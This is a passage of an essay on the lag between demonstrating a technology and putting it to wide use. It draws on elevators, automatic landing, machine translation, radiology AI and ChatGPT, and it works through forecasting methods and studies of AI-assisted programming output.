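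The missing parts arrived around 1950. Stephen Nichols, an elevator engineer quoted by The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first truly operatorless elevator to 1950, in an office building in Dallas. Experts still disagreed about the technology's prospects. Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, thought operatorless elevators were impractical in busy offices, according to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*. In 1950 he applied for a patent on a system that would let operators run the cars from the ground floor by closed-circuit television. Otis soon advertised an operatorless system for such buildings that cost only 2½ percent more to install than operator-run cars, as Time's *Goods & Services* reported.

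The number of American elevator operators kept rising for more than half a century after the first push-button elevators. The Census Bureau counted 68,000 operators in 1930, 97,000 in 1950 and 37,000 in 1970. In New York, the number fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, by a union president's count in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The lag was therefore about 60 years from the first push-button elevators, but only 10 to 20 years from the first system that could handle a busy office.

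Passengers' fear also contributed to the delay. Gizmodo quotes Gray on people who walked into an automatic elevator, saw no operator and walked out. Manufacturers tried to reassure them with a large red stop button and, from 1954, recorded voices, which Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes. A 1945 strike by New York's elevator operators kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and gave owners another reason to automate. These influences overlapped with the technical improvements, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Still, the best-supported cause of the delay before 1950 is that the equipment could not handle heavy traffic. Afterward, automatic elevators replaced operators fairly quickly because the building owner who bought them also saved the operators' wages.

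*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) examined the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census. By 2010, automation had largely eliminated only one of them, the elevator operator, as Time reports. That also makes the elevator an unusual precedent for predicting what will happen to drivers.

### Aircraft that land themselves

Automatic landing took decades to enter airline service, and it never replaced pilots. In 1930 the British researcher F. W. Meredith said that air transport in fog was "immediately practicable", though with some risk, according to The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners*. On August 23, 1937, an American military plane turned toward an airfield, descended and landed automatically, using five radio beacons, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *First Automatic Airplane Landing*. Ten years later an automatic transport plane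 flew 2,400 miles from Newfoundland to England. Its pilot thought the technology was still in the "Model 'T' stage", according to This Day in Aviation's *1 September 1947*.

The engineers who developed automatic landing for airliners were cautious about dates. Taylor (1945), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, called the British program a long-term effort that would not change what airports could offer in the next few years. Charnley's *Blind Landing* describes a design in which radio beams guided the aircraft toward the runway, and a radio altimeter and a magnetic cable guided it through the final landing. The cable did much the same job as the guide wire in an automated highway, but it had to be installed only at a runway rather than along thousands of miles of lanes.

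Safety was harder to prove, because British regulators wanted no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would have taken about 30 million faultless landings. The engineers instead gave each aircraft two or three independent control channels and compared their outputs, so that a single fault would not cause a crash.

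On June 10, 1965, a flight to London with 80 passengers made the first automatic flare on a scheduled service, according to *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965). A flare is the raising of the nose just before touchdown. TravelUpdate's *Which airline made the world's first autoland in passenger service?* notes that the weather was clear. The system was meant for very poor visibility, and a post in the pilots' forum thread *Trident Autoland* dates the first commercial landing in those conditions to January 1969, 31 years after the 1937 demonstration.

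Pilots still land most airliners by hand. The British pilots' union, BALPA, puts automatic landings at fewer than 1 percent of the total. The union has an interest in stressing what pilots do, but the European Commission also notes that the ground equipment is expensive and few airports have it. Pilots are needed for the rest of the flight too. A retired captain quoted in Fortune (2017) says the automatic system cannot turn the plane off the runway. One argument in Fortune (2024) for keeping two pilots is that an Alaska Airlines crew landed safely after a panel blew out of their plane.

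Airlines have never deployed automatic landing in the sense used for robotaxis, with nobody aboard ready to take over. The best-supported reasons are the consequences of a failure and the small saving from automating one part of a flight. An airline that already employs two pilots saves no wages when the computer lands the plane, and gains mainly by diverting fewer flights in fog.

### The 1954 translation demonstration

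On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the organizers had chosen sentences it could handle. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist in charge, said that machine translation in important fields might be achieved within three to five years.

After machine translation was demonstrated in 1954, the US government funded research on it for about a decade. In 1966 an official committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation, and most of the funding ended. The early successes were in narrow fields. In 1977 a Canadian system began translating weather forecasts, which use few words and repeat the same phrases. Free translation reached the web in 1997, and by 2016 Google's service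 had more than 500 million users. The lag after the demonstration was therefore 23 years for use in a narrow field, 43 years for free translation on the web and about 60 years for use by hundreds of millions of people.

Few of the obstacles that delayed automated cars applied to translation. A bad translation rarely injures anyone, most translation requires no license, and no public agency had to build anything. Machine translation was delayed mainly because the 1954 program could do very little of what a translator does. Its vocabulary was 250 words, few enough for a programmer to settle nearly every ambiguity in advance. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in the field, showed why this would not work for a whole language. A reader of "The box was in the pen" knows that the pen is a playpen because a box will not fit inside a writing pen, a fact that grammar rules do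 not contain.

Bar-Hillel also coined the term "first-step fallacy". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) applies it to the assumption that an impressive result in a narrow area puts the field much closer to general ability. Machine translation eventually succeeded by a different method, in which software learns from millions of translated sentences. The 1954 program was not an early version of that software, just as RCA's cable-following car was not an early robotaxi. Mitchell lists translation among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for machines.

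### Hinton's remark about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that software would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. A year later, Stanford researchers reported that their program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists.

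Hospitals began using such software within a few years but kept hiring radiologists. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, and American training programs were offering a record of more than 1,200 places. The Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models and had about 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

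Several causes probably contributed. Most products looked for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is in the image. Regulators had cleared nearly all of them to assist a physician, so a hospital that bought the software still had to pay the physician. A missed cancer can kill a patient and lead to a lawsuit. American insurers usually paid for a physician's reading but seldom paid extra for software, even when it helped the patient. Radiologists also do other work, such as advising doctors and performing procedures, and the demand for scans kept growing.

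The result can differ when one health service employs the readers and keeps the saving, as in a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 80,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each image there. In the trial, software selected the images that needed only one reader, but a radiologist still looked at every image. According to results published in 2023, the number of readings fell by 44 percent, and the radiologists found at least as many cancers.

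Hinton's forecast of what software would be able to do was much better than his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so if the United States had followed his advice, it would have been short of radiologists by the early 2020s.

### ChatGPT after November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". It gained a million users in five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But while more than half the population uses AI in some countries, the share is probably below 10 percent in much of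 Africa, Asia and Latin America.

There was a short lag even with ChatGPT. In mid-2020, about two and a half years before releasing it, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-3, an earlier model that could already write fluent text.

ChatGPT avoided most of the obstacles that automated cars faced. People already had the phones and computers to use it. One company paid for the computing and could start without waiting for a highway department or another industry. Neither OpenAI nor its users needed a license. The users benefited directly, and at first they paid nothing.

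Mistakes were also usually cheap. Suppose a chatbot's draft of a letter is usable seven times in ten. Checking the draft takes one minute, and writing the letter by hand takes ten. If the user writes a new letter whenever the draft is bad, the average time is

1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 minutes

which saves six minutes a letter. A car that failed on three trips in ten would be useless without a driver. ChatGPT could therefore go into use at a level of reliability that would have kept a robotaxi in testing for years.

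Problems arose where mistakes had more serious consequences. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited fictitious cases from ChatGPT. Concern about errors also affected when companies released chatbots. Google demonstrated a comparable one, LaMDA, in May 2021 but did not open a general chatbot to the public until March 2023, partly because it had more of a reputation to lose.

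### What economists have measured

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this approach to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, and found an average lag of 41 years.

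Records of a technology's first use in a country are often missing, so these economists estimate the date from the shape of its later growth. In simplified form, their equation is

y = a + bt + c × ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of the technology's use in year t, τ is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag, and a, b and c are constants. The last term rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens. If c is 1, it adds growth of about 50 percent a year two years after arrival, but only 5 percent a year after 20 years. Rapidly slowing growth is therefore a sign that the technology arrived recently.

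| Technology | Year of invention used | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery (spindles) | 1779 | 117 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The averages cover poor countries as well as rich ones, so they do not estimate how long an inventor's own country will wait. They also depend on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell but 4G from its commercial launch. Automated driving in the United States would have a lag of more than 60 years if dated from a laboratory demonstration, and almost none if dated from its commercial launch.

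Recent technologies also look fast partly because long lags have not had time to appear in the data. The data on 4G end in 2023, so they cannot show a lag of more than 14 years for any country. The sample includes only technologies that became widespread, so it leaves out every invention that failed.

Even so, adoption has probably become faster. Across the whole sample, the lag is 67 percent shorter for technologies invented a century later. If we leave out everything invented after 1990, which removes the mobile networks, it is still about 60 percent shorter. Differences between technologies explain 58 percent of the variation in lags on their own, compared with 28 percent for differences between countries.

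A technology can also be available long before it changes how people work. The economic historian Paul David described this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and did not supply half until around 1920.

Many factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings. These changes were easiest in a new factory, and it made little sense to abandon an old one that still ran well. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, four decades after Edison's power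 station opened.

### Features that go with long lags

Wire-guided cars needed expensive shared roads, and their failures could have serious consequences. Neither highway departments nor car buyers had a good reason to pay first. The table compares the other cases on these features and on whether the work requires a license.

| Case | Costly failures | Shared infrastructure | One party pays for another's benefit | Licensed work | Lag |
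|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | Sometimes | No | No | Rarely | 60 years from push buttons, 10 to 20 from the first system for busy offices |
| Automatic landing | Yes | Yes | Partly: airports equip runways for airlines | Yes | 28 years to the first airline passengers, with pilots still aboard |
| Machine translation | Rarely | No | No | Rarely | 43 years to a free web service |
| Medical images | Yes | No | Often | Yes | A few years as an aid, with radiologists still reading |
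| ChatGPT | Rarely | No | No | No | About two and a half years |

Landing and radiology have most of these features, and in both fields the software works alongside the professionals. ChatGPT has almost none of them and spread the fastest. The harm a failure can do is probably the most important feature, and it helps explain the licenses, because governments tend to license work in which mistakes are dangerous. Translation is an exception. It has almost none of the features but took decades, because the demonstration covered so little of the task.

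Five chosen cases are very weak evidence for any of this. If the features had no effect and each lag was equally likely to be long or short, a given yes-or-no feature would still match all five cases by chance one time in 32. With ten unrelated features, at least one would match perfectly about 27 percent of the time. The classification of the cases is also uncertain. The lag for elevators is long if it starts in the 1890s and fairly short if it starts in 1950, and the choice of date changes which features appear to matter.

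## Forecasting the time from AI capability to use

The time from demonstration to use has varied so much among past technologies that the average is of little use for forecasting from a convincing demonstration. It is usually better to estimate how long each step between the demonstration and the use in question will take. The history of automated driving includes most of these steps.

### Capability, deployment and effects on society

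*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how people predict advanced AI, separates three events that forecasters often treat as one. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products or ways of working. Its effect on society begins when it measurably changes productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

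| Stage | Example from American driverless taxis | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Capability exists | A car takes a passenger through ordinary traffic with no safety driver | By October 2015 |
| Operational deployment | Anyone can hail a driverless taxi, first in one area and then in many | From October 2020 |
| Effect on society | A measurable change in the country's road deaths or driving jobs | Not so far |

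Someone who predicted in 2012 that "self-driving cars" would arrive by 2020 was right if "arrive" meant that the capability would exist, barely right if it meant deployment, and wrong if it meant an effect on society.

The same confusion affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Computer scientists usually predict when such a system will first exist, while economists predict when it will change the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

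The wording of a question can also produce large differences between forecasts by itself. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues say the later date includes time for deployment, though elsewhere they attribute the gap to how the survey framed the question. Framing probably explains much of the gap, since 69 years is a very long time to deploy machines that already outperform people at every task.

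Forecasts about use seem to fail more often than forecasts about capability, though the evidence is thin. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed verdicts on five public predictions. The one correct prediction was about a capability, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four wrong ones were about use. These were predictions that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its list is not a fair sample.

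Even careful forecasters can score themselves generously when a prediction doesn't make clear which stage of deployment it means. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists among Ari Allyn-Feuer's successes a 2016 prediction that Level 4 cars would not be "commercialized or near commercialization by 2021". He was right about the carmakers he had in mind but wrong about Waymo, which had opened its Phoenix service by then.

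### A procedure for estimating the lag

The driving record suggests a procedure with five steps:

1. Name the event. State the task, the place, the scale and whether a person will be standing by.
2. Compare the reliability that the demonstration showed with the reliability that the use requires.
3. Estimate how fast reliability is improving.
4. Add time for gathering evidence, getting permission and scaling up, but count tasks that can run in parallel only once.
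5. Leave some probability that nobody ever deploys the demonstrated design.

How an event is defined can almost settle a forecast of when it will happen. Dan Mayland is a superforecaster, someone with a record of very accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he describes predicting when AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. He found that the institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution, so he could almost rule out 2027, however good the software became.

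The required reliability also depends on which safety standard is chosen. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical systems at around one per 100 million hours. American drivers have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which at an average of 25 miles per hour is about 27 deaths per 100 million hours. If a "failure" means a death, Sifakis's standard is about 27 times as strict as matching human drivers. A system whose reliability doubles every year would take nearly five years longer to meet the stricter standard.

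If reliability doubles at a steady pace, the formula that Perrone applied to computing power also gives the wait here:

t = D × log₂(G)

where D is the doubling time and G is the gap, meaning the required distance between failures divided by the distance the system manages now.

Suppose a company demonstrates a driverless city bus that has a serious failure about once every 5,000 miles, but the city will accept only one every 500,000 miles. If the distance between failures doubles every year, the engineering needed for this 100-fold improvement takes about 6.6 years. The table shows how much the answer depends on the two inputs.

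| Reliability gap | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 19.9 years |

If performance doubles every year, misjudging the gap between demonstrated and required performance by a factor of ten moves the forecast date by 3.3 years. Misjudging the pace of improvement by a factor of two doubles or halves the whole wait. The pace therefore deserves most of the forecaster's attention, but a single demonstration gives no information about it.

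Extrapolating from two early demonstrations can also mislead. The best vehicle in DARPA's desert races covered about seven miles in 2004 and all 132 miles in 2005, a doubling every four and a half months. At that pace, vehicles would have gone 500,000 miles between failures by the spring of 2010, when Google's cars were still finishing their 100-mile routes. If a public service needed that reliability, Google's pace from those routes to the Phoenix opening in 2020 was closer to a doubling every ten months. This figure is rough because it treats needing help and crashing as the same kind of failure. But it suggests that the pace of the desert races, when engineers were fixing the most common problems, was far too fast to extrapolate.

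### What can run in parallel

The bus company has other work to do besides engineering. These times are invented as well.

| Task | Time it takes | Time it adds to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Make the bus 100 times as reliable | 6.6 years | 6.6 years |
| Get the vehicle's design approved | 1.5 years | None, if done during the engineering |
| Buy 50 buses and build a depot | 2.0 years | None, if done during the engineering |
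| Drive 1.5 million miles as evidence | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| Wait while the regulator reviews the evidence | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Open the service in stages | 1.0 year | 1.0 year |
| Total | 12.4 years | 8.9 years |

Doing some of the work in parallel saves three and a half years, but it means spending money earlier. A company that buys its buses two years ahead will have idle buses if the engineering is delayed. Other tasks have to be done in sequence. A regulator, for example, can't review evidence that doesn't exist yet.

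The rule of three requires 1.5 million miles without a serious failure, which 50 buses each driving 100 miles a day would cover in 300 days. A bus that barely met the city's standard would almost certainly fail this test. To have a 74 percent chance of passing, it would need to be ten times better than the standard, which would take another 3.3 years if its reliability doubled every year. The city could avoid the extra wait by allowing a limited service first and collecting much of the evidence from it, which is roughly how Waymo built its safety record.

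Finally, the company may give up, perhaps because it runs out of money or a rival's design turns out better. If the chance of this is 30 percent, and the median wait when the company succeeds is 8.9 years, then the chance of a bus service within 8.9 years is 35 percent. For wire-guided cars, this last step mattered more than all the others, because even a perfectly reliable car would still have needed someone to pay for the road.

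One way to estimate the chance of an outcome is to list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used this method to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They gave ten steps probabilities between 16 and 95 percent and arrived at 0.4 percent. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even ten steps at 90 percent each give only 35 percent.

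Multiplying the probabilities of each step is sound if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and if there is no other route to the goal. Both conditions are easy to violate. A bus company can raise money more easily once its vehicle works, so the estimate of its chance of funding should assume that the vehicle works. In 1997, multiplying the chances that states would build dedicated lanes, agree on a design and persuade drivers to buy equipment would have given a suitably low probability for automated highways. The same calculation would have been wrong for automated driving in general, because cars with their own sensors needed none of those things.

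### Designs that nobody deployed

Anyone who averages past lags will tend to leave out the designs that never went into service, because their lags have no end date. This makes the average too short.

Suppose engineers demonstrate ten designs. Four enter service, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, and six never do. The four take 12.5 years on average, but only two of the ten designs enter service within that time. A forecaster who looked only at the four might give a new design an even chance of entering service within 12.5 years, when the rate for all ten was one in five.

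A long wait also suggests that a design will never enter service. Four of the ten designs eventually did, so a new design starts with a 40 percent chance. Seven had not been deployed after 15 years, and only one of those ever was, so a design still waiting at that point has about a 14 percent chance. It has probably failed, even though the average wait makes it look merely overdue.

The guide wire and the platoon of magnet-following cars both worked in demonstrations, but neither became a regular service for private cars on public highways. Leaving them out makes automated driving look quicker to deploy than it was, but counting them as early robotaxis makes it look too slow, because nobody spent the 62 years between GM's 1958 demonstration and the 2020 taxis finishing a single design.

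A better measure would be the share of all demonstrated designs that had entered service after 5, 10 or 20 years. Calculating it requires a list of the failures, which is harder to compile than a list of successes.

### Why experts misjudge the gap

Mitchell describes AI research as cycling between "springs", when confidence and funding surge, and "winters", when they collapse. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1984 the researcher Drew McDermott imagined funding drying up after "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", and a winter began about five years later.

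Besides the first-step fallacy, she blames several other habits of thought, including the assumption that whatever people find easy must be easy for a machine. People underestimate how much work their brains do to see, move and understand a situation because they are mostly unaware of it. In 2016 Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, suggested that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, either then or in the near future. A driver needs about a second to see that a row of cones closes a lane, and Waymo's cars were still getting this wrong in November 2026.

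Misleading names also lead people to overestimate what programs can do. Researchers have called tests "reading comprehension" or "language understanding", and journalists then reported that computers read better than people. The programs had outscored people on one test, sometimes by exploiting statistical quirks in its questions. Mitchell also criticizes the assumption that intelligence can be separated from a body and its experience of the world.

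Her account explains well why a forecaster might underestimate the gap, but it is less useful for predicting the pace of progress. In 2021 she thought the cycle of AI springs and winters was likely to continue, but the five years since have brought very fast progress and no winter.

### Whether AI will spread slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. Sarma and colleagues cite it for the view that AI will face delays like those electricity faced in factories. Organizations have to change how they work, regulators have to approve new uses, and workers may resist. On this view, the number of people who sign up for a chatbot is a poor guide to how much it has changed their work. Andrej Karpathy also expects AI to spread slowly, because turning a demonstration into a product means raising its reliability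 from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9% and beyond.

There is some evidence of a similar delay in medicine. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems that match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use them widely. Programmers adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release.

Those who expect AI to spread faster reply that most AI is software, which can reach users over the internet without changes to roads, and that many of its errors are easy to undo. Companies and countries are also competing to use it. Sufficiently capable AI might speed its own adoption by learning how an organization works and solving the problems that prevent its use.

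This last argument is plausible but has limits. If AI cut the bus company's engineering from 6.6 years to one, the total would fall from 8.9 years to 4.3 rather than 3.3, because the company would still have to wait two years for the depot. AI might help design the depot, but the buses would still have to drive the 1.5 million miles.

The reliability that users demand matters for software too. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents in 2025 could complete half of the programming tasks that take a person two and a half hours, but could reach an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of about 20 to 30 minutes. The length of task that agents could handle was doubling every seven months, so a customer who wanted 80 percent instead of 50 on the same tasks had to wait another 16 to 20 months. Even 80 percent is probably too low for many professional uses without supervision. AI agents have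 improved a great deal since, but customers who need higher reliability still have to wait longer.

Slow diffusion would give workers and governments more time to adjust, but it would not protect anyone from dangers that don't depend on wide deployment. A single group could use a capable model to break into computer networks or help make a biological weapon, even if hardly anyone else had adopted it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that cost hardly matters for a catastrophic act that need only happen once. A company could also use AI to speed up its own AI research, with little of this visible to outsiders. For these dangers, the relevant forecast is when the capability will first exist. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest that safety measures should be tied to capabilities, while labor policy can respond to observed effects.

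### What happened to programmers' output

AI tools should spread quickly in programming because the product is software, most mistakes are reversible, and programmers need no license. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

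| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180 percent increase in commits therefore became a 30 percent increase in releases. The researchers attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with equal weights, finished output is

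y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where x is the amount of code and h is the amount of human effort available to deal with it, both compared with a starting value of 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code, it would reach only 1.26. But if human effort also doubled, output would be 2.27. The equal weights are an assumption, and the real model has several layers, but the example shows why better code-writing tools alone may soon stop helping.

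The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for internal use, where much of the benefit could be.

When human review limits how much AI output an organization can use, it can send less of the work to people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI, and found that they did. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an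 AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not increase.

This is good evidence that ordinary mistakes did not become more common, but weaker evidence about rare, serious ones, such as a security flaw that nobody notices for a year. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that human scrutiny has declined across 224 organizations that work on AI. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. On changes made without AI, the figure was 46 percent.

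The studies partly support the advocates of slow diffusion. Human work did limit the gains from AI, but one company removed part of that obstacle in little more than a year by changing its process. It could do so because it set its own rules for checking code, whereas a robotaxi company cannot choose to skip a regulator's review.

### How accurate recent AI forecasts were

Unlike the carmakers' promises, forecasts of AI since 2025 have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

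Todd's forecasts were also too low. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster writes that mid-January predictions of the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

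Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate, while others were too low or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median forecaster expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath for 2025, and the result was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters underestimated AI's score on a test of hacking skill by 20 percentage points. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reviewed their own scenario of extremely fast progress and found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

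Most of these forecasts concern capability, so they do not contradict the slow-diffusion view. Todd's revenue figures challenge it more, because revenue depends on people using the product. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed that figure by July. Revenue can grow quickly without changing how most work gets done, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a lag of decades before AI is in wide use.

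### The forecast for automated cars in 2030

Bengio and colleagues report that experts expect deployment of automated vehicles to "still be limited in 2030" because of cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulation. The forecast comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Respondents estimated what percentage of American ride-hailing trips would be in vehicles at Level 4 or above, given a baseline of 0.27 percent for the last quarter of 2024.

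The median expert predicted that 20 percent of trips would be driverless at the end of 2030, and the public's answer was 12 percent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The experts expected a 74-fold increase in six years, slightly faster than doubling every year. Their forecast was "limited" only in the sense that four trips in five would still have a driver.

Mayland, answering the same question, expected 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030. He checked how the institute had calculated the baseline, looked at how other technologies had spread, and assumed the figure would double each year. He then imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. Tesla might have turned many existing cars into robotaxis at once, or regulators might have stopped growth for a year after a bad accident. The median expert expected 7.3 percent in 2027, which Mayland thought gave too little weight to physical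 and regulatory barriers. He compares AI capability to a battery that charges quickly and discharges more slowly.

Waymo's ridership is early evidence of who is right. Its announcements imply about 150,000 paid rides a week in November 2024 and slightly more than 500,000 two years later. If total ride-hailing trips have not changed, Waymo's share of them has risen from 0.27 to about 0.9 percent. Doubling every year would have brought it to 1.1 percent, so even Mayland was a little too optimistic, unless Waymo's competitors make up the difference. To reach 7.3 percent in 2027, the industry would need about four million driverless rides a week, eight times Waymo's present number.

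Experts in the same survey gave even odds that AI would score 75 percent by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath. If Todd's figure of 94 percent covers those problems, AI passed that mark about four years early. The experts were much too cautious about AI's ability in mathematics and probably too optimistic about how many people would be riding in driverless taxis by 2027.
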